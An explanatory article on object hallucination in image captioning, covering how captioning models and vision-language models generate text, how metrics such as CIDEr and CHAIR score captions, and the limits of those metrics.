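# Object hallucination in image captioning, and what it shows about plausible and accurate output

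## How a captioning model turns an image into a sentence

Image captioning means automatically writing a sentence that describes a picture. Neural networks have done this in fluent English since about 2015, but some of their captions name objects that are not in the picture. Researchers call this error object hallucination. The hallucinated object is usually one that would fit the scene.

*Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) begins with a photograph of a woman on a cell phone and two models' captions for it. Neural Baby Talk produced "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench," but there is no bench in the photograph. TopDown produced "A woman is talking on a cell phone," which is correct. The caption with the bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, a standard measure of caption quality, while the correct one scored 0.54.

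The bench is especially surprising because the model that produced it was designed to tie a caption's nouns to things in the picture. The model, described in *Neural Baby Talk* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2018), first writes a sentence template with blanks, each linked to a region of the image. An object detector then supplies the words for the blanks. The bench still got into the caption, and the score went up, because of how these systems write captions and how researchers grade them.

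### Encoder and decoder

In *Show and Tell*, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2014) built one of the first captioning models that learned the whole task from examples. They borrowed the design from machine translation, where one network, the encoder, turns a sentence into a list of numbers, and a second, the decoder, turns those numbers into a sentence in another language. They replaced the first network with an image encoder already trained to classify photographs. Their decoder was a recurrent network, which handles one word at a time and keeps a memory of what came before.

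At each step the decoder assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The notation is P(word | image, words so far), where the bar means "given". Multiplying the steps together gives the probability of a whole caption:

P(caption | image) = P(w₁ | image) × P(w₂ | image, w₁) × P(w₃ | image, w₁, w₂) × …

When the decoder predicts the last word of the bench caption, it has the picture and the eleven preceding words, "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a". Those words alone would narrow the choice to a few nouns, such as bench, couch or chair. The formula does not fix how much of the final probability comes from the picture and how much from the words.

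In the *Show and Tell* model, the image entered only once, before the first word. Vinyals and colleagues tried supplying it again at every step and got worse results, because the network fitted noise in the image. Many later models, including TopDown, use attention, which lets the decoder draw on different parts of the image as it generates the caption. In one version, from *Self-critical Sequence Training for Image Captioning* (Rennie, Marcheret and colleagues, 2016), the encoder represents the image as a 14 by 14 grid. For each new word, the network assigns a weight to each of the 196 locations and passes the weighted average of their features to the decoder.

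A captioning model is trained on photographs with captions written by people. At each position in a caption, the model receives the image and the words the person had written so far, and outputs probabilities for the next word. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word the person actually wrote, summed over the caption. A probability of 0.5 for that word adds 0.69 to the loss, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the network's parameters to reduce this total. Anything that helps predict the person's word lowers the loss, whether it is visible in the photograph or is a common pattern in English captions.

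During training, a captioning model predicts each word from the earlier words of a caption written by a person, but in use it relies on the words it has already generated. Rennie and colleagues point out that mistakes can then accumulate, because the model never trained on its own output. If it wrongly writes "bench", for example, it uses that word to help predict the next one.

### Choosing the words

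The decoder supplies probabilities, and a separate procedure picks words from them. The simplest procedure is greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at every step but can miss the most probable sentence. Suppose that after "A woman" the word "talking" has probability 0.5 and "with" has 0.4, but the most probable continuation after "talking" has probability 0.3 and the most probable one after "with" has 0.6. Greedy decoding picks "talking", which gives a combined probability of 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, while "with" would have given 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24.

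Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several partial sentences, extending all of them, and discarding all but the best few after each word. Vinyals and colleagues kept 20 and found that greedy decoding lowered their results by 2 points on BLEU, an older word-overlap score from machine translation. Rohrbach and colleagues kept five in their main comparison. Sampling instead draws each word at random in proportion to its probability, so the same picture can yield different captions, sometimes with an unlikely word.

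None of these procedures checks the caption against the picture. If the decoder puts most of its probability on "bench", greedy decoding selects "bench", and beam search very likely does too.

### Photographs with five captions each

Most of this research uses MSCOCO (Microsoft Common Objects in Context), a large collection of everyday photographs. According to *Microsoft COCO Captions* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2015), the dataset's makers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pairs of 80 object categories and various types of scene, to find pictures of several objects in their natural surroundings. Paid workers then wrote five captions for each image. Researchers use these reference captions both to train models and as the standard for scoring their output. Rennie and colleagues used 113,287 images for training, 5,000 for tuning and another 5,000 for testing.

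The instructions to the workers shaped the captions a model learns to produce. They had to describe all the important parts of the scene in at least eight words, leave out unimportant details, and not begin with "There is". A reference caption is therefore a selective summary, and a picture may contain a chair that none of its five captions mentions. Chen and colleagues found that some words are much more predictable than others. A person who sees an elephant in a picture will probably mention it, while people use a word like "bright" inconsistently.

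MSCOCO's annotators also outlined and labelled the objects in the photographs that belong to its 80 categories. The captioning scores of the time did not use this information.

### How CIDEr, METEOR and SPICE grade a caption

*CIDEr* (Vedantam, Zitnick and Parikh, 2014) proposes a score for how closely a caption matches the way most people would describe the image. The metric splits the caption and each reference into sequences of one to four words. Each sequence gets a weight that rises with its frequency in the sentence and falls with the number of images whose references contain it. A sequence found in the references for every image would have a weight of zero, while "cell phone" has a high weight. The weights form one vector for the caption and one for each reference, and CIDEr measures how closely the vectors point in the same direction, averaged over the references and the four sequence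 lengths. CIDEr-D, the version that Chen and colleagues adopted for MSCOCO, also penalises differences in length, limits the credit for repeated words, and multiplies the result by ten, so scores can exceed 1.

Vedantam and colleagues designed their metric to measure how human-like a caption is, rather than how much people like it, because "what humans like often does not correspond to what is human-like." When Chen and colleagues collected one more human caption for each test image and graded it as if a machine had written it, it scored 0.854 against five references. By the end of 2016, Rennie and colleagues had a model that scored 1.147 on the same evaluation server (papers usually multiply by 100 and write 114.7). The model was better than people at producing wording that several people would share, but not at describing photographs.

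METEOR also compares words, but more flexibly. It pairs words in the caption one to one with words in a reference, accepting synonyms, paraphrases and different forms of a word as well as exact matches. It then combines the proportion of the caption that was matched with the proportion of the reference that was matched, and lowers the score when the matching words are scattered or out of order.

In *SPICE*, Anderson, Fernando and colleagues (2016) observed that metrics based on shared word sequences treat "A young girl standing on top of a tennis court" and "A giraffe standing on top of a green field" as similar, because both contain "standing on top of a". To avoid relying on wording, their SPICE metric breaks a caption into small claims, such as that there is a girl, the girl is young, there is a court, and the girl is on top of the court. It does the same with the reference captions and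 measures the overlap. For the entries in a 2015 captioning competition, SPICE had a correlation of 0.88 with human judgments of quality, compared with 0.53 for METEOR and 0.43 for CIDEr.

Even so, SPICE also scored the false "bench" caption higher, at 0.22 against 0.13 for the correct one. Only METEOR scored the correct caption higher, at 0.26 against 0.23. All three metrics penalise a wrong noun, as Rohrbach and colleagues explain, but a caption can make up the loss by getting enough other words right, and the longer caption had more chances to match. None of the three uses the photograph. They compare text with text, so "bench" lowers the score because it is missing from the references, and a real object that nobody mentioned would lower it in the same way.

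### Training directly for the score

Cross-entropy training does not optimize CIDEr, and CIDEr cannot simply replace the cross-entropy loss. CIDEr is computed on a finished sentence of discrete words, so it provides no gradient for adjusting the model's parameters. To get around this, Rennie and colleagues used a reinforcement learning method they called self-critical sequence training.

They start from a model already trained by cross-entropy. For a training image, the model produces one caption by sampling and another by greedy decoding, and both get a CIDEr score against the references. The difference between the scores decides what happens next:

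signal = CIDEr(sampled caption) − CIDEr(greedy caption)

If the sampled caption scored higher than the greedy caption, training raises the probability of its words, and if it scored lower, training reduces that probability. The method is called self-critical because the baseline is the greedy caption, the model's own normal output, so it doesn't need a second network to estimate how good a caption should be. It raised the best CIDEr result on the MSCOCO server from 104.9 to 114.7. It also increased the share of captions with a false object in several of the models that Rohrbach and colleagues tested.

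Researchers still build on self-critical training. For example, *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Image Captioning* (2025) starts from it and applies a newer reinforcement learning method to image captioning. CIDEr is also still in use, for instance in *Vision-Based Natural Language Scene Understanding for Autonomous Driving* (2026), which is about written descriptions of traffic scenes.

### From recurrent networks to vision-language models

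Today's captions mostly come from vision-language models, which are large language models that also receive images. Their basic design resembles that of captioning models from 2014. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba that combine an image encoder, a large language model, and a small network that converts the encoder's output into the form the language model takes in. In the previous generation, Qwen 2.5 VL, the vectors for the patches of the image go into the language model's context just as the vectors for words do, according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026).

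Newer models pass much more of the image to the decoder. The *Show and Tell* decoder received a single vector, while Google's Gemma 3 receives 256. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3's encoder cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, averages neighbouring patches down to a grid of 16 by 16, and passes on the resulting 256 vectors. In Qwen3-VL, the number of vectors varies with the size of the image.

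The decoder has changed even more. The recurrent decoder of 2014 learned English only from image descriptions, so every sentence it trained on came with a photograph. The language part of Qwen 2.5 VL was already a trained language model when it was connected to an image encoder and trained further on images. From text alone, it could already predict what people sit on while they talk on the phone. In the four-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, the image encoder has about 417 million parameters, roughly a tenth of the total, although parameter counts don't measure how much each part influences a given word.

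The decoder, trained largely on text, still writes the caption one piece at a time, basing each piece on the image and on what it has already written. Richer visual input should make it less likely to mention a bench that isn't there, but stronger associations between things that usually occur together could make this error more likely. The architecture alone does not show which effect is larger.

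### How early was the 2018 study?

Translation researchers had found text generators inventing content a year before Rohrbach and colleagues did. Koehn and Knowles (2017), in *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, trained systems on one kind of text and tested them on another. They gave a film subtitle, the German for "Look around you", to a neural system trained on translations of the Koran, and it returned "Take heed of your own souls." An older statistical system, trained on medical documents, returned "Schaue by dich around." This is useless, but any reader can see that it is broken, whereas nothing in the neural output shows that it is wrong. Koehn and Knowles worried that such "hallucinated content" would mislead people who use translation to get the gist of a foreign text. In 2018 Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, in *Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, used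 the same word for translations "completely untethered from the source material".

Translators have long had terms for two qualities that can diverge in captions. Fluency is how naturally the output reads, and adequacy is how well it preserves the meaning of the source. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) explains that a judge can largely assess fluency from the output alone but needs the source to assess adequacy. For *Domain Robustness in Neural Machine Translation* (2019), human annotators graded adequacy by reading each translation beside its source. On unfamiliar kinds of text, they found the neural translations more fluent and the older statistical ones more adequate.

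The closest precedent is *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, in which Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) trained models to write basketball game reports from tables of statistics. In one report, the Houston Rockets won "in front of their home crowd", although the game was in Salt Lake City according to the same report. Wiseman and colleagues called this a hallucination and guessed that the model produced the phrase because it was "presumably likely according to the language model". They also measured accuracy, using the tables as ground truth. Of the facts that could be extracted from the generated reports, 47% matched the table for one model and 71% for the best one.

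To get those percentages, however, they first had to train another program to extract names and figures from the prose and identify what each figure referred to. It found only about 60% of the facts it should have, and even on reports by professional writers, only 92% of what it extracted agreed with the table. It could not check a remark about the crowd, because the table had no entry for that.

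Captions are simpler to check because the MSCOCO annotators had already labelled the objects in each photograph, for other purposes, from a fixed list of 80 categories. A program with a list of synonyms can find the object words in a caption and check each one against the labels, without a bilingual reader or a trained extractor. Rohrbach and colleagues built their metric, CHAIR, on these labels and the reference captions. For the photograph of the woman on the phone, CHAIR counts three objects in the Neural Baby Talk caption and marks one, the bench, as false.

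## What counts as a hallucinated object

A caption contains an object hallucination if it says that an object is in the image and the object is not there. Only the caption's wording and the picture determine this. The caption about a woman sitting on a bench contains such a hallucination.

### Errors that resemble it

Omitting an object is a different fault from hallucinating one. Rohrbach and colleagues set omission aside because a caption is a summary and isn't expected to list everything. They also cite a film-description contest in which human judges cared more about correctness than detail, and a study in which visually impaired people disagreed about whether a caption should cover more or get less wrong. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* (2025) allows that an omission could also count as a hallucination, but notes that researchers currently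 give it less weight. A model that captioned every picture "a photograph" would never hallucinate an object, so a low hallucination rate means little without some measure of how much the captions cover.

Misnaming is harder to separate from hallucination. A caption that calls a dog a cat asserts the presence of a cat that isn't there, so taken literally it meets both conditions. But the word "cat" refers to an animal in the picture, while nothing in the photograph of the woman on the phone corresponds to "bench". Researchers disagree about how to classify this error. *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) lists a cat called a dog under wrong attributes, separately from nonexistent objects. *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2025) treats apples described as peaches as an object-level hallucination.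 CHAIR does not distinguish misnamed objects from invented ones. In one of Rohrbach and colleagues' examples, the TopDown model calls an animal lying on the ground a cat, and this counts as a hallucination just as an invented bench does.

The distinction matters for explaining the error, since a misnamed dog suggests poor recognition and an invented bench suggests a different cause. But people find it hard to apply. Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, had three annotators mark the false parts of each of 20,000 answers to questions about images. Annotators were to label an error an invention if the thing was not in the image, and a mischaracterization if it was there but the answer described it wrongly. They still often confused the two, even on answers that people had written to contain one particular kind of error.

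Other mistakes concern objects that are in the picture. *HalLoc* (2025) separates wrong properties of one object, such as "white shelf", from wrong relations between two, such as "man holding an apple". Wrong counts are harder to classify. "Three elephants" for a picture of two asserts one elephant too many, but CHAIR only checks whether the category appears in the image, so it would not count this as an error.

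Chen, Min and colleagues distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with the input, from factuality, which is agreement with established knowledge. Their example of a factual error is a model that identifies the Louvre as the Egyptian pyramids. To catch that mistake, a reader has to know what the Louvre looks like. Mickus and colleagues count a detail as hallucinated if the image doesn't support it. Their annotators had to mark "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the beach could be anywhere in the tropics, but they could accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower was in the background.

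### Is the object there?

Even the second condition can be hard to settle. MSCOCO has a category for dining tables but none for coffee tables or side tables, and people call all of them "table". If a caption mentions a table and the picture shows a coffee table, the caption is correct, but checking it against the labels alone would count it as an error. Rohrbach and colleagues therefore also accepted any object that appeared in the reference captions.

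Some cases stay doubtful even when people look at the picture. *Interpreting and Mitigating Hallucination in MLLMs through Multi-agent Debate* (2024) gives the example of a table with a bag on it and no food, which may or may not count as a dining table. Neuhaus and Hein (2025), in *RePOPE*, had two people recheck 500 MSCOCO photographs used in a polling benchmark. Of the objects the benchmark labeled absent, 1.7% were visible and another 4.3% were ambiguous. One question was whether a teddy bear is a bear. These shares are small, but hallucinations are also a small share of what a good model writes.

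A painting of a ship raises a similar problem, because the shape of a ship is visible where there is no ship. Annotators of Open Images, another large collection of labelled photographs, mark such objects as depictions. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018) reports that they did so for 5.45% of the boxes they drew. The caption "a painting of a ship" asserts only that there is a painting, so it is accurate if the painting is there, whether or not the dataset's labels include a ship.

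### Does the caption assert it?

The caption "No cars are visible" contains the word "cars" but is true only if the image shows none. People write such captions too, though rarely. Van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016), in *Pragmatic factors in image description*, found negations in 0.54% of the human captions in MSCOCO and 0.56% of those in Flickr30K, a similar dataset. Most of the Flickr30K examples noted that something was missing, usually a shirt. People tend to use negations when a scene differs from what they would expect, so the missing object is often one that would fit the scene.

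Researchers disagree about how to treat hedges such as "possibly a remote control". *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) does not penalise hedged objects, and for "fork or knife" it requires only one of the two to be present. Mickus and colleagues told their annotators to ignore the hedge and judge the claim without it. A hedge warns the reader, and penalising it would discourage the warning. But a caption that says "possibly a remote control" still makes the reader think a remote control is more likely, and a model that put "possibly" in front of every object would escape the first condition.

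The picture can also imply an object outside the frame. "People waiting for the bus" mentions a bus without placing it in the image. But if a photograph shows a man holding a leash that runs out of the frame, the caption "A man walking his dog" is false as a description of what the image shows, even though there probably was a dog. "A man holding a leash, with the dog out of shot" would be fine. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) would call the dog in the first caption an extrinsic hallucination, because the image cannot confirm it. In an intrinsic hallucination, the object is definitely not there.

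### NAME-Bench

*Not Every Mention Is a Claim* (Hsu, Kirtane and Huang, 2026) calls a mention non-assertive if it names an object without claiming that the object is in the image. It introduces NAME-Bench, a benchmark that measures how often automatic checks mistake such mentions for hallucinations.

Five openly available vision-language models described MSCOCO photographs in detail, using greedy decoding. The models were LLaVA-1.5 and four newer ones: two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and LLaVA-OneVision-2. A program then searched the captions for words belonging to the 80 MSCOCO categories. It skipped the bare word "table", which often refers to something other than a dining table.

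Each mention has two independent properties, usage and presence. Usage is whether the caption asserts that the object is there, which OpenAI's GPT-4o judged from the text alone. Presence is whether the MSCOCO annotators had labelled the object in that photograph. Of the 25,497 mentions, 9,610 are concrete (asserted and present), 8,690 are hallucinated (asserted and absent), and 7,197 are non-assertive, whether or not the object is there.

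Hsu and colleagues deliberately collected more non-assertive mentions than occur naturally. In captions of random photographs, these made up 1.3% of object mentions for LLaVA-1.5 and between 4.2% and 5.0% for the newer models. GPT-4o sorted the non-assertive mentions into four subtypes. The last two columns of the table give the share each metric counted as hallucinations, as a range over the five models.

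| Subtype | Example | Mentions | CHAIR | THRONE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | "possibly a remote control" | 3,083 | 49–59% | 55–62% |
| Depictive | "a painting of a ship" | 2,180 | 36–52% | 58–66% |
| Purpose | "a bench for people to sit on" | 1,238 | 34–38% | 29–62% |
| Negation | "no cars are visible" | 696 | 30–68% | 0–14% |

To check the labels, two people independently annotated 250 of the mentions. They agreed with each other on 91.8% of the usage labels and with GPT-4o on an average of 90.9%. Agreement with GPT-4o on the subtype was highest for negation, at 98.9%, and lowest for hedging, at 82.6%. The benchmark leaves out many awkward cases, because Hsu and colleagues discarded about 45% of the mentions that GPT-4o had first labelled non-assertive. Some were part of a compound such as "hot dog", and others fitted none of the four subtypes, such as "a road where cars usually drive".

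### What the metrics count

CHAIR looks only for object words, so it counts "no cars are visible" as a false mention of a car. Depending on the model, it counted between 46% and 54% of non-assertive mentions as hallucinations. It passed over most of the others because the object was in the picture, not because it recognised the wording.

THRONE, a metric from Kaul, Li and colleagues (2024), uses language models to judge whether a caption implies that an object is there. It handled negation well, but overall it counted between 48% and 55% of non-assertive mentions as hallucinations, and it did worse than CHAIR on paintings and other depictions. Because THRONE uses small, older language models, Hsu and colleagues also tried a stronger one, Llama-3.1-8B. It still counted 41% of the non-assertive mentions in the newer models' captions as hallucinations, including half of the hedged ones.

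These mistakes matter more for newer models because they invent fewer objects than LLaVA-1.5 and use more non-assertive language. Hsu and colleagues estimate that non-assertive mentions make up about 2% of what CHAIR counts as hallucinated for LLaVA-1.5, but 28% to 37% for the four newer models.

A model can therefore improve its score without becoming more accurate. Suppose CHAIR finds 100 false objects in the captions of one of the newer models. Between 28 and 37 of them would be non-assertive. If further training eliminated all four subtypes of non-assertive mention, the count would fall to between 63 and 72, although the model would invent as many objects as before. CHAIR also penalizes "possibly a remote control" and "a remote control" equally when there is no remote control, so a model could replace all its hedges with flat claims without worsening its score.

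### What the detectors flag

Hallucination detectors are meant to work on unlabelled images. Most of them use signals from inside the captioning model to score each object mention, and flag those that score high enough. Hsu and colleagues tested twelve detectors, setting each one's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 10% of concrete mentions. At that setting, the detectors flagged between 14% and 80% of non-assertive mentions, depending on the detector and the captioning model. The average was 56% for detectors trained on labelled examples and 31% for those that need no training.

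Different detectors failed on different subtypes. One detector, SVAR, measures how much attention the model gives to the image as it produces the object word. It flagged at least 97% of negations for every model, which makes sense, since the model can't attend to a car that isn't in the image. It flagged no more than 22% of depictions, where the image does contain something that looks like the object. The trained detectors did badly on both depictions and hedges.

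For LLaVA-1.5, adding about 100 non-assertive examples to the training data cut the trained detectors' false alarms on such mentions to between 4% and 6%. For the newer models, reaching 5% to 10% took five to ten times as much data, and the detectors then caught fewer real hallucinations. Part of the difficulty is that the newer models word their hedges differently when the object is absent. A detector given only the text could tell hedges about absent objects from hedges about present ones better than chance for all four newer models, but not for LLaVA-1.5. Hedges and hallucinations seem to share some verbal signs.

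The result holds even if hedges are treated as weak claims that the detectors are right to flag. Hsu and colleagues tested this by relabelling every hedge as an assertion and retraining the detectors. On the newer models, the detectors still flagged between 29% and 58% of the remaining non-assertive mentions. The result may not hold for every model, since the benchmark covers one prompt, 80 kinds of object and five fairly small open models, and none of the leading commercial ones.

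### Is "hallucination" the right word?

The 2025 survey by Chen and colleagues explains that in psychology, a hallucination is an experience that resembles perception but has no external stimulus. Computer vision researchers first used the word for a useful technique, sharpening blurry pictures by filling in plausible detail, and only later for an error.

Critics of the word "hallucination" have two main complaints. The first is that it treats software as if it had a mind. The Associated Press already advises journalists to avoid language that gives AI systems human characteristics, according to Meir, in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook*. The second is that it makes a product's faults sound like something that happens to it. The Inclusive Naming Initiative argues in its *Word List* that the term lets the makers of language models evade responsibility, and recommends plainer terms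 such as "factual error" or "false positive". In August 2026 the Associated Press received a public request to ban the word as "inaccurate" and "industry-friendly", but it did not seem ready to change its position, according to PetaPixel's *AP Stylebook Was Asked to Ban 'Hallucinate' When Referring to AI Mistakes* (2026).

The most common alternative is "confabulation", the clinical term for filling gaps in memory with false accounts that the speaker believes. Briefly's *Stop saying AI 'hallucinates'* argues for this term on the grounds that a hallucination is a conscious perception, whereas a language model asserts falsehoods. But "confabulation" also comes from psychology, and makes sense only for someone with memories and beliefs. LIMSWiki's *Hallucination (artificial intelligence)* describes all these terms as loose analogies with the human mind.

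Applied to captions, "hallucination" suggests an error in perceiving the image and "confabulation" an error in describing it, but experiments are needed to tell which occurred. "False positive" implies neither cause and describes an invented bench exactly, though it is already the usual name for a detector's false alarms. Researchers have mostly kept "object hallucination", which causes little confusion as long as it means only that a caption asserts an object that is not in the image.

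## Counting false objects in captions

Rohrbach and colleagues built the metric CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) on MSCOCO's annotations. It covers only the 80 labelled categories.

### How CHAIR works

The program takes each caption through four steps:

1. Split the caption into words and turn plurals into singulars, so that "dogs" becomes "dog".
2. Find two-word names such as "hot dog" and treat each as a unit, so that a hot dog does not count as a dog.
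3. Use a list of synonyms to map words to the 80 categories, and ignore words that are not on the list. "Player", for example, maps to person.
4. Compare these categories with the objects in the image. Any category that is not in the image counts as hallucinated.

The synonym list prevents false alarms. *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a picture whose reference caption mentions a puppy. If the list did not map "puppy" to "dog", the program would count a model's correct "dog" as a hallucination.

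An object counts as present if it appears in either the annotators' labels or the reference captions, which the program converts into categories the same way it converts the model's caption.

CHAIR then gives two scores:

CHAIRi = hallucinated object mentions ÷ all object mentions

CHAIRs = captions with at least one hallucinated object ÷ all captions

The bench caption names three objects, one of them false, so its CHAIRi is 1/3. Its CHAIRs is 1 because the only caption being scored names a false object. The correct caption, without the bench, scores 0 on both.

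Researchers normally compute the scores over thousands of captions. This invented set has four:

| Caption | Objects found | Not in the image |
|---|---|---|
| "A cat on a bed" | cat, bed | none |
| "A cup and a spoon beside a laptop" | cup, spoon, laptop | spoon |
| "A horse in a field" | horse | none |
| "A puppy on a couch with a remote and a book" | dog, couch, remote, book | remote, book |

Three of the ten mentions are false, so CHAIRi is 30%. Two of the four captions contain a false mention, so CHAIRs is 50%. If the book had really been in the last picture, CHAIRi would fall to 20%, but CHAIRs would stay at 50%, because a caption with one false object counts the same as a caption with several.

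### Why the labels are not enough

The reference captions include some objects that the labels miss, such as coffee tables, and the labels cover real objects that none of the five caption writers mentioned. Rohrbach and colleagues found that using either source alone inflated the hallucination rates.

Even the combined list has gaps. Reviewers for *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) checked 600 MSCOCO images and found that 13.1% of the objects had no box in the original annotations. These omissions have a limited effect on CHAIR because it checks only whether a category appears in the image at all, so one unlabelled person in a crowd makes no difference. According to Kaul and colleagues, the annotators labelled at least one example of about 99% of the categories present in each image.

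According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of vision-language models, researchers often run CHAIR on human-written captions to estimate how much of a score comes from such gaps. These captions have to come from outside the reference set, because a reference caption checked against itself would never be counted as having a false object.

### The 2018 results

Rohrbach and colleagues applied CHAIR to a range of captioning models on the standard MSCOCO test images. Between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions contained a hallucinated object, depending on the model. Neural Baby Talk, the model that produced the caption with the nonexistent bench, had the lowest rate.

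The rates were mostly higher when the test pictures differed from the training pictures. For the TopDown model, 8.4% of captions included a false object on the standard test. This rose to 11.3% when the researchers split the data so that test captions contained pairs of objects that had not occurred together in training. It was 12.1% when they left some kinds of object out of training.

They also tested whether CHAIR reflects what people want from a caption. They took 500 test images with captions from five models, and had three paid workers rate each caption from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). For each image, they calculated the correlation between the average ratings and an automatic score, then averaged the correlations over all the images. CIDEr alone had a correlation of 0.282. Adding 1 − CHAIRs raised this to 0.321, and adding 1 − CHAIRi instead raised it to 0.322. The correlations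 for METEOR and SPICE improved by similar amounts.

The gain is small and the correlation remains weak, but the result suggests that people dislike false objects more than CIDEr penalises them. The workers rated captions by preference, so the study does not show how often CHAIR is right about a particular object. Later researchers checked that directly and found that CHAIR makes more mistakes as captions get longer and more varied.

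### Longer captions

Captions in 2018 were about nine words long, and Rohrbach and colleagues found no obvious relation between a model's average caption length and its hallucination rate. Vision-language models can write hundreds of words about a picture, which makes CHAIRs hard to interpret.

Suppose each object mention has a 7% chance of being false and the errors are independent. The chance that a caption with n mentions has no false object is 0.93ⁿ. With 3 mentions, about 20% of captions contain an error (1 − 0.93³ = 0.196). With 12 mentions, about 58% do (1 − 0.93¹² = 0.581). The error rate per mention is the same in both cases, but the model's CHAIRs score nearly triples.

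*CLOSE* (Wang and Lai, 2026) reports results for four openly available models asked to describe 500 MSCOCO photographs, with a limit of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) per caption. Recall, in the last column, is the share of the objects in the images that the captions mention.

| Model | Average tokens | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 118 | 14.0% | 50.0% | 80.1% |
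| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 188 | 7.6% | 34.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 402 | 9.5% | 57.8% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 437 | 11.0% | 58.0% | 79.5% |

LLaVA-1.5, from 2023, is the oldest of the four and has the highest error rate per mention. Yet Qwen3-VL and Qwen3.5 do worse on CHAIRs, because their captions are more than three times as long.

Errors are not completely independent. *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models* examined 16,000 human-checked captions and found that inaccurate descriptions occurred mostly in the later parts. One explanation it offers is a snowball effect, in which an early mistake leads to more. If errors cluster this way, fewer captions will contain an error than the formula predicts.

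Wang and Lai counted 431 false objects in 500 captions by LLaVA-1.5. If these had been scattered at random, about 58% of the captions would have contained at least one, but only 50% did. Qwen3-VL produced 440 false objects, which would have affected 59% of its captions if scattered at random and actually affected 58%. Assuming that false objects occur independently is therefore a fair approximation for these models.

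CHAIRi is less sensitive to length, but it counts every mention of an object, so a long caption can lower the percentage by repeating real objects, without removing any errors. Wang and Lai also counted each object only once per caption. By that count, LLaVA-1.5 named 1,232 real objects and 431 false ones, while Qwen3-VL named 1,212 real and 440 false. False objects made up 26% of LLaVA-1.5's total and 27% of Qwen3-VL's, so most of the difference between their CHAIRi scores seems to come from repetition.

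### Why CHAIR needs recall

A model can also lower both scores by naming fewer objects, so they mean little without recall. In the table above, Qwen2.5-VL has the lowest hallucination rates, but it also mentions the fewest of the objects in the image. The trade-off can be much steeper with Wang and Lai's system, which blocks the object mentions most likely to be false. At its strictest setting, it cut LLaVA-1.5's CHAIRs from 50.0% to 3.6%, while recall fell from 80.1% to 53.7%.

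Recall alone would be just as misleading. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) discusses a test in which a language model checks whether a caption mentions a given object. A "no" means the caption left the object out, not that it invented anything. Wordy models do well on this test because they mention more things.

### What a list of 80 categories misses

CHAIR cannot detect a false object outside its 80 categories, such as a guitar or a shoe. *Mitigating Open-Vocabulary Caption Hallucinations* (Ben-Kish, Yanuka and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a picture of a child playing the drums, captioned "A man playing the guitar". CHAIR finds no error in this caption, because guitars have no category and "man" and "child" both map to person. It also misses the error when a caption calls a goose a duck, since both map to bird.

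The word matching also produces false alarms. Kaul and colleagues note that the synonym list maps "seat" to chair, so "toilet seat" counts as a chair. "Orange" counts as a fruit even when it describes a colour. This happened so consistently that *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models* (2026) removed the word from its main results.

Such mistakes were rare in the simpler captions of older models. Wang and Lai looked for three kinds: "orange" as a colour, verb forms such as "seated" and "tied" that the program reduces to "seat" and "tie", and objects that the caption says are absent. These made up 9 of the 431 hallucinations that CHAIR counted for LLaVA-1.5, but 127 of the 440 for Qwen3-VL.

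Removing them lowers CHAIRs from 57.8% to 46.0% for Qwen3-VL but only from 50.0% to 49.4% for LLaVA-1.5, so the newer model moves from behind to slightly ahead. If each object is counted once, the share of false objects is then 21% for Qwen3-VL and 26% for LLaVA-1.5. The newer model is therefore more accurate, but by a smaller margin than in the original CHAIRi scores.

One remedy is to use a longer list of objects. Dai and colleagues extended CHAIR to NoCaps, a set of photographs chosen to include objects that MSCOCO lacks, by grouping its 600 classes into 139 broader categories. But someone has to draw up the categories and synonyms for each new dataset, and CHAIR still can't check objects outside them. Three newer metrics use language models to avoid some of this work.

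### OpenCHAIR: images made to order

Ben-Kish and colleagues wanted to check any object a caption might name, so they needed pictures with a much wider range of known objects, which they generated. They gave a language model, Llama 2, examples of MSCOCO captions and had it write new ones in a similar style about more varied things. An image generator, Stable Diffusion XL, then made a picture for each new caption. After the researchers removed the faulty 3% of pairs, the benchmark had about 5,000 images and 2,400 types of object, including corkscrews, tricycles and pine cones. More than half of these types appear no more than three times.

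To score a captioning model, a program extracts the concrete nouns from each of its captions. For each noun, a language model reads the sentence used to generate the picture and judges whether such a picture would contain the object. OpenCHAIR is the share of objects judged absent. It needs no synonym list because the language model can already match synonyms.

The researchers checked more than 400 of these decisions by hand, and did the same for CHAIR on its own images. Most mentioned objects are real, so a metric that never reported a hallucination would be right most of the time. The researchers therefore used balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on real objects and accuracy on false ones. Across four captioning models, OpenCHAIR scored between 0.930 and 0.945, and CHAIR between 0.774 and 0.899.

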